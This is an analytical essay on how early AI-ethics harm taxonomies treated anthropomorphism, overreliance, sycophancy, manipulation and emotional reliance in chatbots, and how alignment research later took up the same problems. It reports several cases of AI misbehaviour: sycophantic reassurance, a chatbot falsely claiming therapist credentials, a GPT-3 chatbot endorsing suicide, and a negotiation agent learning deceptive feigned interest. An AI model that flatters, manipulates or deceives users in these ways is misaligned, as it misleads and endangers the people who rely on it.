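# Anthropomorphism and overreliance in early language-model harm taxonomies, and their later adoption by alignment research

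## What are these harms, and who studied them?

In 2021 and 2022, several groups of researchers published lists of ways language models might hurt people. Most of these researchers worked in AI ethics, either at universities or in the responsibility teams of technology companies. Alongside biased output and leaked personal data, the lists included harms that arise from conversation itself: people treating a chatbot as human, trusting it too much, being influenced by it or depending on it for company. Researchers in the neighbouring field of alignment, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, now work on some of the same problems. It is hard to settle whether the lists came first, partly because researchers in the two fields used the same words for different things.

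### From language model to chatbot

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, and after this stage it has no particular tendency to respond to a user. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one large model at this stage supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

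It can take surprisingly little to get from the first kind of behaviour to a conversational agent, a system that interacts with a user through dialogue. In a paper from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of the user's message. The model then responded like the assistant in those conversations. It often avoided harmful behaviour too, although none of the examples showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. Ordinary software passes each message to the model, displays the reply and stops the model before it writes the user's next line as well. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the result as a model playing a character, and warns that readers who take words like "knows" and "thinks" too literally will overestimate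 how much the program resembles a person.

Developers then usually add preference training. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one; Askell and colleagues showed users two at a time and typically asked which was more helpful and honest. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with that model. The main form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert credits with the "reliable, warm, and engaging" answers that users now expect. It works on whole answers, so it shapes tone as much as content. The score only approximates what the developers want. If the people comparing answers like reassurance, training will push the chatbot towards reassurance, even when the reassuring answer is wrong. Preference training is now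 one of several stages, but it matters most for the harms below.

### Five harms in one conversation

Suppose a man who lives alone has had stomach pains for three weeks and needs to see a doctor. He describes the pains to a chatbot and says he hopes they are only stress. The chatbot first says "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this," then agrees that stress is the likely cause.

Someone who takes a machine's apology as a sign that it is sorry is anthropomorphising, which means attributing human traits, such as feelings, understanding or a stable identity, to a machine. The usual definition in psychology, which *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) takes from Epley and colleagues (2007), covers humanlike attributes, motivations, intentions, beliefs and emotions. People do this even without language to encourage them. Gonçalves (2025) notes in *In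 Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". Design can also encourage it. For *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers included several such design choices in their instructions for a deliberately human-like chatbot, telling it to speak in the first person, express emotions, have a personal history and a body, validate the user's feelings and make friends.

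Overreliance is accepting or acting on a system's output when it is wrong or when the system is unsuited to the task. The man over-relies if he cancels his doctor's appointment because of what he read. Following good advice from a system fit to give it would not be overreliance, so a user's trust alone is not enough to identify it. Even an unpersuasive system can lead to overreliance. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) reproduce an exchange from a 2018 study by Bickmore and colleagues, with death recorded as the potential harm. A participant told Apple's assistant Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock with the back pain as its label, and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until ten.

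Sycophancy is a fault in the model's output, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. The man said he hoped it was stress, and the chatbot told him it was. Had he written that he feared cancer, a sycophantic model might have agreed with that too. The reply would be sycophantic even if he ignored it and went to the doctor. He could also over-rely on a chatbot that wasn't sycophantic but was simply mistaken.

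Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing their reasoning, distorting their mental state or putting them under pressure. If a user says he is going to ring his sister, for example, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without him, the reply makes him feel guilty about leaving without giving him a reason to stay. Unlike sycophancy, which changes the answer to suit the user, manipulation changes what the user thinks or does. The definition leaves open whether manipulation must be intentional, which matters for systems whose behaviour comes from training rather than a script.

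Emotional reliance is depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that harms the user or displaces human relationships. It develops over time. A man who talks to a chatbot for one evening is not emotionally reliant on it, but he probably is if he talks to it every night for months and stops calling his sister. Dinan and colleagues worried that a companion chatbot could create "an unhealthy reliance on a bot" and leave people less tolerant of the limited patience of humans. They also granted that the same product might relieve loneliness, and that human-like relationships with these systems may be harmful or beneficial. Attachment alone is therefore not enough to show harm, which depends on how the attachment affects the person's life.

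Each of these five can occur without the others, but one might also lead to the next. A warm manner could make the man feel heard, so that he confides more and gives the answers more weight. Agreement is pleasant, so he might come back, and once he does so nightly, a little pressure to stay could work better on him than it would have at the start. Each of these steps is a hypothesis. Dinan and colleagues imagined something similar, a companion that always tells people what they most want to hear, even where that reinforces addictive patterns, and asked whether society should regulate it like a drug.

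People can also respond to a machine as if it were a person without believing anything false about it, as was clear decades before language models. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program of that name which he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It looked for keywords and rearranged the user's sentence, so that "I am" followed by any words became "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Users assume the question has a purpose, so they supply the knowledge and insight that they credit to the program. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, printed an exchange in which a user complained of a stomach ache and then a headache, and ELIZA suggested a psychological reason for the second. He also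 described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. Accounts differ on why he built ELIZA. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* presents it as a technical demonstration whose effect on people alarmed its maker, and quotes his 1976 remark that short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built it to study how people interpret machines. The 1966 paper gives this argument some support, since it proposes experiments on what makes a machine's output credible. In that paper, Weizenbaum also saw "a certain danger" in people increasingly making important decisions in response to such output.

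### Two communities in 2021

By 2021 two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, had reasons to care about that danger. Both have older roots, but *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates their formation as fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations began deploying AI systems. The labels are rough, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some people treat alignment as a third camp while others treat it as a branch of either ethics or safety. Here, "alignment research" means the technical safety work.

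AI ethics drew on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. Its researchers asked who was harmed by systems already in use, and they cared most about fairness, accountability and transparency, which give the field's best-known conference, FAccT, its name. Companies also employed AI ethics researchers. The Dinan paper, for instance, had seven authors, including researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and its Responsible AI team, academics from two universities, and an independent ethics adviser.

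Alignment research began further from any product. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the chance that machines far more capable than people would cause a catastrophe. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into an engineering agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. By 2021 the field had safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and the newly founded Anthropic, nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers posted and debated technical essays. Roytburg and Miller later found that alignment and AI ethics researchers seldom wrote papers together.

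Dinan and colleagues used "safety" to cover harmful behaviour by chatbots. The effects ranged from a user feeling insulted to stronger stereotypes in society and, in a crisis, a user's death. They called the concept ill-defined because what counts as safe language varies between cultures and changes over time. They preferred to think of safety as the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats, rather than as the absence of risk.

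Alignment researchers primarily thought of an unsafe system as one that pursued something other than what people intended. *Alignment of Language Agents*, which DeepMind researchers published in March 2021, traced accidental misalignment to a designer's mistake in specifying the system. The researchers noted that most earlier discussion had imagined a machine acting on a person's behalf, often in the physical world, and had paid comparatively little attention to systems that only produce text. At the end of that year, Askell and colleagues offered a broader and more practical test, under which an aligned system is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their brief notes on those words would cover the bad advice about stomach pains: an assistant should be honest about the limits of its knowledge and give consequential advice with modesty and care. But they do not mention a user's attachment to the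 assistant.

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers blame failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities. On that reading, an alignment researcher looking at the man's conversation would ask what in training had taught the model to reassure him. An ethicist would ask why a company had put this product in front of lonely people, and who is harmed when it fails. This is a useful guide to emphasis, but the 2021 papers do not divide so neatly. Dinan and colleagues came close to an alignment argument when they named the objective as one cause of harm, because developers judged chatbots on how human-like and engaging they were and none of the usual measures accounted for safety. Askell and colleagues, on the alignment side, called the evaluation of current models "an essential safety project".

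### What a list of harms can do

A harm taxonomy is a list of the ways a technology may hurt people, grouped by type or cause. Dinan and colleagues wrote one with three entries: a chatbot may produce harmful content itself, go along with a user's harmful content, or give unsafe advice in an emergency or a medical matter. The best-known taxonomy, from DeepMind, is much longer. Development teams can use a taxonomy to decide what to look for before release. Researchers can use it to agree on names for things they might otherwise describe separately, and regulators can attach duties to its categories.

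Listing a harm takes less work than measuring, predicting or preventing it. An informed guess or a single case is enough to write "users may trust medical advice too much". To measure the harm, researchers have to give people wrong advice under controlled conditions and count how many accept it, ideally against a group who read the same words on an ordinary web page. To predict it, they also have to work out which users it will affect, how many of them, and under what circumstances. Preventing it requires a change to the product and evidence that the change helped. Xu and colleagues (2020), whose work Dinan and colleagues describe, trained a filter to recognise requests for medical advice and return a stock response. The filter would have blocked the bad answer about stress but done nothing about the man's nightly conversations on other subjects. Even good tests can show only that particular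 errors are present, not that there are none, as Dinan and colleagues said of their own.

The same limits apply to any claim about who saw a harm first. A harm's inclusion in a 2021 list is good evidence that its authors thought it worth naming, but little evidence of whether they had seen it happen. That is why the DeepMind team later sorted its risks into observed and anticipated ones.

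## What did DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy say about trust in chatbots?

Three of the 21 risks in DeepMind's taxonomy arise from conversation with a chatbot. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) argued that people might see a fluent chatbot as something like a person, and then rely on it too heavily and tell it too much. They began the work in autumn 2020, finished it in summer 2021 and posted it that December, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of what they wrote about trust was a forecast, and they labelled overreliance and manipulation as anticipated risks. The few studies they cited support the forecast less firmly than their summaries imply.

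### How the team compiled the list

All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, including Zac Kenton, lead author of *Alignment of Language Agents*. They gathered risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, and from news articles and civil society reports, and added others from their own experience. They relied on reading and expert judgement, and did not run experiments or interview chatbot users. They left out the benefits of language models, the harms of training them, risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and risks specific to particular applications. They sorted the remaining risks into six areas.

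| Risk area | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | 4 | Stereotypes; worse performance for some social groups |
| Information Hazards | 3 | Leaking private data, or inferring it correctly |
| Misinformation Harms | 3 | False statements; bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious Uses | 4 | Disinformation; scams; code for cyberattacks |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | 3 | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploitation of users' trust |
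| Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms | 4 | Energy use; poorer jobs; unequal access |

The team usually illustrated a risk with a short dialogue. In the one for bad medical advice, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and the model replies that it is probably a hangover. A footnote explains that these are symptoms of an aneurysm and require emergency care.

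They also labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Observed risks were well documented and now needed a mitigation strategy and a way of testing models for them. Anticipated risks still needed work to establish how likely they were and in what circumstances they would matter.

The taxonomy could label a risk "observed" even if nobody had been hurt. It gave bad medical advice that label, citing a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. When medical practitioners testing the chatbot asked whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, it replied, "I think you should." The answer was dangerous, but no real patient received it. The taxonomy classed overreliance as only anticipated. For the man with stomach pains, the false reassurance would therefore count as an observed risk and his trust in it as an anticipated one.

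The team did not apply the labels "observed" and "anticipated" consistently, either. The only chatbot risk they labeled observed was that an assistant with an implied gender or ethnicity would reinforce stereotypes. Much of the evidence came from commercial voice assistants, including five in South Korea that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that most such products did not yet use language models, but they still called the risk observed. Evidence from older technology also suggested that people trusted human-like machines too much, yet they called that risk anticipated.

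### From human-like language to misplaced trust

Weidinger and colleagues argued that because people mostly use language with other people, someone who talks to a fluent chatbot may begin to think of it as human-like. The user may then credit it with traits that usually accompany fluent speech in a person, such as a stable identity, empathy, an ability to see another point of view, and rational reasoning. These assumptions lead the user to overestimate what the system can do and trust it too much. The user then either brings it problems it cannot handle or acts on its answers without checking them. The paper described users who don't check the answers as giving up effective control, because they miss errors they could easily have caught.

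The team's invented dialogue for this risk begins with a user who feels anxious and sad and thinks they need therapy, "Or a friend!" The chatbot replies that it is "a fully qualified CBT practitioner" (a cognitive behavioural therapist) and asks when the user feels anxious. The dialogue is a vivid example of unsafe use, but it does not isolate the risk it is meant to illustrate. A user could believe the chatbot's false claim about its qualifications without attributing any feelings to it, just as someone might believe a false claim on a website.

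The argument also has a gap. It works only if an impression of warmth or personhood raises the user's estimate of the system's accuracy, but people often find someone kind without thinking them a good source of medical advice.

Weidinger and colleagues cited Kim and Sundar (2012), *Anthropomorphism of computers*, as evidence of that link. Kim and Sundar tested whether people who treat computers socially believe the machines have human qualities or respond that way without thinking. They built versions of a health website with or without a human-like agent, and with low or high interactivity. They then compared people's conscious attributions of humanness with their less deliberate evaluations of the site in human terms. They found evidence for the unthinking kind, which they called mindless anthropomorphism, and reported implications for how credible people judged the site's information to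 be.

This experiment supports the idea that a user can know a chatbot is a machine and still respond to it socially, as Weizenbaum's secretary had done. But the DeepMind team described it as an experiment on chatbots, and wrote that users gave more credence to information from the more human-like ones, when it was in fact an experiment on a website. Judging information credible is also not the same as acting on it when it is wrong. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) describe the findings as mixed on whether mindlessness or anthropomorphism drives these social responses.

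In the 2018 study that the exchange with Siri came from, people drew dangerous conclusions from a conversational assistant. The team cited the study under misinformation, to support the point that wrong information about dosages can lead people to harm themselves. It would have been at least as relevant to overreliance, although nothing in that exchange depended on Siri seeming human.

Weidinger and colleagues also described a consequence for people other than the user. If a chatbot appears to have intentions and an identity of its own, people may hold it responsible for what it produces and pay less attention to the company that built it. Suppose the man with stomach pains ends up in hospital. His family might blame the chatbot, as they would a careless doctor, when the more useful question is why the developer released a product that gave such advice. The team cited earlier work on "agency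 washing" in related technologies, but did not measure how often people shift blame in this way.

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" said that research on human interaction with powerful language agents "is sparse", and suggested that this was partly because specialists in human-computer interaction had little access to such systems. These specialists were best placed to study users' trust, but usually only a few research groups and application developers could work with the underlying models. DeepMind was one of the companies that had them.

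### Private information and manipulation

A person who trusts a chatbot may also confide in it. In another of the team's dialogues, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot says that it depends on the user's mood and asks how they are feeling. By answering this friendly question, the user would disclose their emotional state, which they would not do in a recipe search. Weidinger and colleagues worried that companies could use such disclosures for surveillance or to build addictive applications.

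DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy proposed two reasons why users might disclose more to a human-like chatbot. They may trust it as they would a person, or they may know it is not a person and so have no fear of being judged. For the second reason, the taxonomy quoted Alison Darcy, founder of the mental health company Woebot: "when you remove the human, you remove the stigma entirely". The two reasons may apply to different people, or even to the same person. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine, as a way to prevent oversharing, should make those who trust it like a person more guarded, but it could make those who fear judgment more open.

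As evidence, the team cited a 2019 experiment by Ischen and colleagues, reporting that people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. *Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), a thesis that includes the experiment, gives a more cautious account. The researchers compared chatbots with different levels of human-like cues, both with each other and with an interactive website. Participants felt equally comfortable disclosing personal information in every condition.

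Ischen did find an indirect effect. Visual, identity or conversational cues made a chatbot seem more human. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human tended to be less concerned about privacy, and those who were less concerned tended to disclose more. Ischen describes these effects as small. The researchers controlled which chatbot each participant used, but not how human it seemed or how worried the participant felt, so the evidence of cause is weaker for the later steps than for the first. The experiment fits the taxonomy's explanation of how disclosure might happen, but it does not show that human-like features lead people to disclose more overall.

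Another of Ischen's results fits poorly with the DeepMind team's starting assumption that people naturally see a system as human-like when it uses natural language. Participants did not find conversational agents more human-like than interactive websites, and they rated a chatbot with few human-like cues as less human-like than the website. Conversation alone was evidently not enough to create the impression. Ischen studied agents that communicated on behalf of brands, and a model that can talk fluently about anything might well produce a different result, but the research closest to the DeepMind team's claim did not support it.

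The taxonomy also covers nudging, which it defines, following Thaler and Sunstein, as changing people's behaviour predictably through the way choices are presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. In conversation, a speaker can do this by raising one topic before another, framing a disagreement in a particular way or steering towards a subject on which the other person is likely to open up. Weidinger and colleagues thought a chatbot could in theory do all of these, and considered this hazardous when the nudging was hidden from the user, unintended or harmful. They cited *Alignment of Language Agents* on this point, so the taxonomy's treatment of manipulation drew partly on alignment research.

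Their main evidence that a machine could learn such tactics was a bargaining experiment by researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech, reported in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two players had to divide a small set of books, hats and balls. The full set was worth ten points to each player, but the two valued the individual items differently, and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

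The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between crowd workers and trained small neural networks to imitate them. The resulting model wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. They improved it by having it practise against a fixed copy of the original model and adjusting it according to the points it won. They also had it plan ahead. Before each turn, it generated ten candidate messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

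The improved system sometimes asked for items that were worthless to it, then gave them up as if making a concession. In one negotiation with a person, only the two hats had any value for the system. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four books. When the person refused, it offered to take just the hats. It scored ten points out of ten and the person scored six. Lewis and colleagues had not programmed this tactic. They reasoned that people in the training data had generally been honest, so a model that merely imitated them was unlikely to produce a deceptive message. A system that chose messages by expected score, however, would pick a deceptive one whenever it was expected to score well.

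This is good evidence that optimising for a goal can produce deceptive language that nobody designed, but it is limited evidence about manipulation of chatbot users. The researchers reported "numerous cases" of feigned interest but did not count them, so it is unclear how much the tactic contributed to the scores. The system was also not especially effective against people. The version that combined practice with planning averaged 4.6 points to its human partners' 4.2, but it reached a deal in only 57 per cent of negotiations, against 77 per cent for the imitator. It tended to repeat the same demand, and people often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in.

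Lewis and colleagues told participants that their partners were human, and few seemed to realise otherwise. The experiment so could not show whether behaving like a person makes a machine more persuasive to people who know it is a machine. Weidinger and colleagues described it as two agents negotiating with each other after reinforcement learning, although the practice partner did not learn and the final tests included people. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, they cited it as showing that a model trained on one person's chat history could predict that person's replies, but the networks had learned from the negotiations of many crowd workers.

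### Disappointment, addiction and well-being

The user in the therapy dialogue asks for a therapist or a friend. The chatbot offers only to be a therapist, and the accompanying discussion covers what could go wrong with therapy but doesn't address the request for a friend.

Weidinger and colleagues listed "companionship agents" among the things language models could make possible, but none of their 21 risks is emotional reliance. The psychological harm they linked to anthropomorphism was disappointment when someone tries to use a chatbot for a purpose it does not suit. Their passage on privacy mentions addiction, but the concern there is that a company might use what people reveal to build addictive applications, not that a person might become attached to the conversation itself.

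The taxonomy came closest to discussing that possibility when it compared chatbots with recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or game to offer a user next. It argued that a chatbot trained to do well on the same measures might share their faults. It cited research linking recommender systems to polarisation and reduced well-being, and a study that found online video recommendations could "induce excessive use behaviour". Users who followed a chatbot's recommendations might likewise find that their time had been "not well spent".

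The comparison perceptively identified a commercial reason for the harm, since a company that profits from attention has an incentive to build a chatbot that holds it. But it was only a brief analogy. Someone who watches too many videos does not usually think that the recommender cares about them, whereas a companion chatbot may tell them every evening that it does. The taxonomy had described anthropomorphism a page or two earlier but did not connect it to this comparison. Connecting the two would have led to something like the worry that Dinan and colleagues raised about companion chatbots in the same year. The taxonomy's discussion of chatbots cited their paper, but for what it said about stereotypes.

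One of the borrowed effects, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's stereotype, is the closest the chatbot area comes to sycophancy. The authors saw that agreement as a problem because the user had said something prejudiced. In the aneurysm dialogue, the model's answer was both reassuring and false, but they treated it purely as misinformation. They did not ask whether a model might give reassuring answers because people like such answers.

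The team didn't explain why they said so little about attachment, but their scope may be part of the reason. They excluded risks that depended on specific applications, so they could discuss conversational agents in general but had less occasion to examine a product sold as a friend or partner.

### The revision of June 2022

Six months later, the same 23 people published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at the FAccT conference. It described the method more fully. Researchers at DeepMind had held interdisciplinary workshops to identify existing risks and ones that might emerge, then reviewed the literature to deepen the analysis and look for gaps. They mentioned that future researchers might also use interviews and case studies.

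The revised version of the taxonomy renames two of the six areas. "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" becomes "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and the last area becomes "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" keeps its name but gains a fourth entry, on manipulation, although the stated total is still 21 risks. In 2021, the word "manipulation" appeared in the heading of the passage on private information, but the overview table described that risk only as obtaining private information. The revised version has one entry on users' trust and disclosure and another on the chance that human-like interaction will "amplify opportunities for user nudging, deception or manipulation". The second entry adds that chatbots might learn to trigger well-known cognitive biases.

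They also moved the 2012 experiment on mindless anthropomorphism to the entry on manipulation, still describing it as a finding about conversational agents, and dropped the claim that users find human-like chatbots more credible. Under overreliance, they replaced that claim with a statement from Google's People and AI Research group that people who confuse an AI with a human being sometimes disclose more than they otherwise would, or rely on it more than they should. The 2021 version had used the same statement in its discussion of privacy. That statement is about people who mistake a machine for a human, so it does little to support the harder claim that knowing the difference doesn't protect people.

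The conference paper covered emotional harm even less than the earlier version, where it was already marginal. It dropped the therapy dialogue and the other invented exchanges, the mention of disappointment, and the passage comparing chatbots with recommender systems, including its warning about well-being. Of this material, it kept only a phrase about recommending addictive applications more effectively. The shorter format probably accounts for some of the cuts, but a reader who saw only the published taxonomy would have found almost nothing in it about loneliness or attachment.

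The 2022 revision was more specific about prevention. The 2021 paper had attributed the chatbot harms partly to training objectives and partly to product design, but its later discussion of where risks originate covered only training data, model structure, computing costs and malicious users. Its most direct suggestion about overestimated abilities was to develop better methods for explaining how models work, since opacity can hide a system's true capabilities. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues proposed careful product design, along with penalising or filtering certain kinds of output, such as a chatbot's references to a "self". To address stereotypes, they suggested giving assistants non-gendered voices or offering a choice of many voices.

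Such a filter might stop a chatbot from claiming to be a qualified therapist or from telling the man with stomach pains how sorry it is. Ischen's results suggest it could change users' impressions, since chatbots with fewer human-like cues did seem less human. There is less reason to expect a change in behaviour, because users were equally comfortable disclosing information to each version. The filter also wouldn't stop a chatbot from manipulating people through its choice of topics, because it can do that without mentioning itself.

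The paper offered no test of the proposal. It predicted that many anticipated risks would be observed in time, but gave detailed evidence and mitigations only for risks already labelled "observed". Stereotyping was the only chatbot risk with that label. One sentence on filtering and design, at the start of the section, covered overreliance, disclosure and manipulation together.

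## What did other ethics and industry teams list between 2019 and 2022?

DeepMind's team was one of several that wrote about users' trust in these years. In 2019, Google's designers began advising product teams on misplaced trust. Five months before DeepMind posted its list, researchers from Facebook and two universities gave a name to chatbots' tendency to go along with whatever the user said. Most of these teams covered one or two of the five harms well and omitted the rest. Attachment got the least attention, and even the fullest description of it was an aside.

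### Agreement and bad advice

Dinan and colleagues studied "chit-chat" models, chatbots that have no task except to talk freely about anything. These models learn from conversations in sources such as Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles. The researchers named three kinds of unsafe behaviour.

In the first, which they called the instigator effect or Tay effect, the chatbot itself introduces harmful content. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in March 2016 because it produced offensive language. What counts as harmful can depend on who is listening. For example, a chatbot called Alana read out "Santa Claus is definitely dead" from a Washington Post article, and they listed the sentence as inappropriate for children.

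In the yea-sayer effect, the user introduces the harmful content and the chatbot goes along with it. Researchers testing Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, told it that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo replied "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues also called this the ELIZA effect, because Weizenbaum's program repeated users' words back to them without understanding the context. A reply such as "I agree with you!" is unsafe only when it answers something hateful, so a filter that checks only the chatbot's replies will miss it.

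They also worried that a chatbot might agree with a user who hinted at self-harm. They thought people might be especially likely to say such things to a machine, because users had been open with chatbots about their mental health. They supported that last point with an announcement on the website of Oracle, a software company, which is thin evidence for such an important claim.

The impostor effect occurs when a system gives unsafe advice in a medical matter, an emergency or a conversation about self-harm. Dinan and colleagues gave the example of Siri setting an alarm for someone taking OxyContin. They noted that the harm is often physical, so people can measure it objectively. They also thought this effect harder to fix than the instigator effect. Better data and modelling might stop a chatbot from volunteering abuse, but to avoid the yea-sayer and impostor effects, a system has to recognise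 a dangerous situation and respond appropriately, for example by consulting a human expert.

The man with stomach pains would have experienced the impostor effect, but it is less clear whether he would have experienced the yea-sayer effect. The researchers defined the yea-sayer effect by the harmful content of what the user says. The chatbot agreed with him uncritically, but his hope that the pains were only stress was not prejudiced or hateful. Their category is therefore narrower than sycophancy, which includes agreeing with an innocent mistake.

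Dinan and colleagues blamed the yea-sayer effect on a lack of contextual understanding, meaning that the chatbot cannot tell what it is agreeing to. Alignment researchers who later measured sycophancy suspected instead that training had rewarded models for pleasing people. A more capable model should agree less if Dinan and colleagues were right, but it might become better at agreeing if training rewards agreement.

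Dinan and colleagues did see how a poor measure of success could hide the problem. They cited an estimate that between 5 and 30 per cent of what users said to chatbots was abusive. In one study of possible responses, avoiding the subject did most to stop users from repeating the abuse. In another, changing the subject kept users highly engaged. They pointed out that a strategy could do well on such measures and still fall short on safety, because a chatbot must also avoid seeming to condone what the user said.

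### An imaginary companion

They listed "trust and relationships" among the matters outside their scope, along with privacy leaks and energy use. The three-sentence entry deals mostly with the need to be open that a chatbot is not human.

Shortly afterwards they returned to the subject while explaining how values can conflict. Their running example was an imagined companion chatbot, always available to any number of lonely people. They thought it might leave its users reliant on it, impatient with humans and less motivated to see other people.

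That loss of motivation could make the harm hard to reverse because, unlike someone who is merely busy with a chatbot, a person who no longer much wants to see friends may not feel that anything is missing.

Building a convincing "close friend" might also lead developers to collect more intimate conversations, so relieving users' loneliness could mean less privacy for them. And the benefits and harms might fall on different people. If a companion comforted millions of users and harmed a handful, a utilitarian could accept that, while someone who put individual rights first might not.

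The same passage describes a companion that always tells people what they most want to hear. The researchers saw a conflict here between letting people choose for themselves and protecting them from choices they would regret. They suggested that designers could ease this conflict with default settings and nudges that make the better choice easier. DeepMind's team soon listed some kinds of nudging by chatbots as a hazard.

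This describes sycophancy more closely than the yea-sayer effect does, because the chatbot's answers follow the user's wishes on any subject. Dinan and colleagues did not connect the two. They also didn't discuss a real companion chatbot in this passage, although the commercial chatbot Replika had been available since 2017. The passage shows that people in the field could foresee emotional reliance in some detail by July 2021, but not that they thought it likely or saw studying it as their job.

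### Why fluent text invites trust

Dinan and colleagues cited a 2018 study by Araujo, which reported that users saw chatbots as "a different type of interaction partner" from websites and computers, partly because of their human-like design. From this they presumed, in their own word, that chatbots would raise different safety problems from language models in general. Ischen's experiments are a reason to be careful with that presumption, because participants found conversational agents no more human-like than interactive websites.

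*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, March 2021) had offered a more general account, which applies to any fluent text, whether or not it comes from a chatbot. When people listen to someone, they decode the words and also automatically work out what the speaker knows, believes and is trying to do. The paper argues that a language model joins words together according to patterns in its training text, with no intention of communicating anything, but that readers still interpret the result in the usual way. Any meaning that seems to come from a mind behind the text is therefore the readers' own contribution. The paper calls a system that produces such text a "stochastic parrot".

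Bender and colleagues thought this could mislead researchers as well as the public. As an example of harm, they cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after automatic translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. They reasoned that such mistakes could be harder to spot in longer, more fluent passages, which lack the cues that might warn a reader. They also warned that extremists could use language models to produce material in bulk.

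In the translation case, the police only had to take a plausible phrase as a faithful translation. Nobody had to think the software was kind or conscious, so this is overreliance without much anthropomorphism. The example also doesn't depend on the weak step in the DeepMind team's argument, from an impression of warmth to a belief in accuracy.

The paper's more famous claim, that language models work without any reference to meaning, was controversial. Later in 2021, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. Its discussion of the philosophy of understanding tentatively concluded that it might be premature to doubt that future models could understand language. But the warning about trust does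 not depend on who was right, because a model could understand a good deal and still get a translation wrong, and its readers could still credit it with more understanding than it had.

The Stanford team's chapter on misuse dealt with people who use a model to write cheap, convincing text aimed at particular individuals or groups. In those cases a person uses the model to manipulate others, whereas the chatbot that makes a man feel guilty for ringing his sister may do so without anyone directing it to. The team also noted that developers build many products on a few models, so those products may all inherit the same faults. This is relevant to all five harms. By that reasoning, if a model flatters people, a homework tutor and a medical assistant built on it could both do the same.

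### Design advice at Google and Microsoft

Some of the earliest advice came in manuals for product teams. Google's People and AI Research group (PAIR) published the first edition of its *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) on 8 May. It was written for product managers and for the designers who plan how people will use a product, and it drew on data and insights from more than a hundred people. Extracts in PAIR's *People + AI Research 2019 Symposium Reader* (2019) set "calibrated" trust as the goal, meaning that a user should trust the system in some situations and double-check it in others. The group suggested prompting users to check an answer when the system's confidence was low and the stakes were high. A chatbot that did this might have told the man with stomach pains not to rely on its answer alone.

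This was sound advice about overreliance two and a half years before DeepMind's list, but it concerned AI products of every kind, and the 2019 extracts don't mention human-like design. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, an undated version of one of the guidebook's chapters, discusses human-like design directly. DeepMind's team quoted PAIR's statement about people who confuse an AI with a human, so that statement had been published by the end of 2021.

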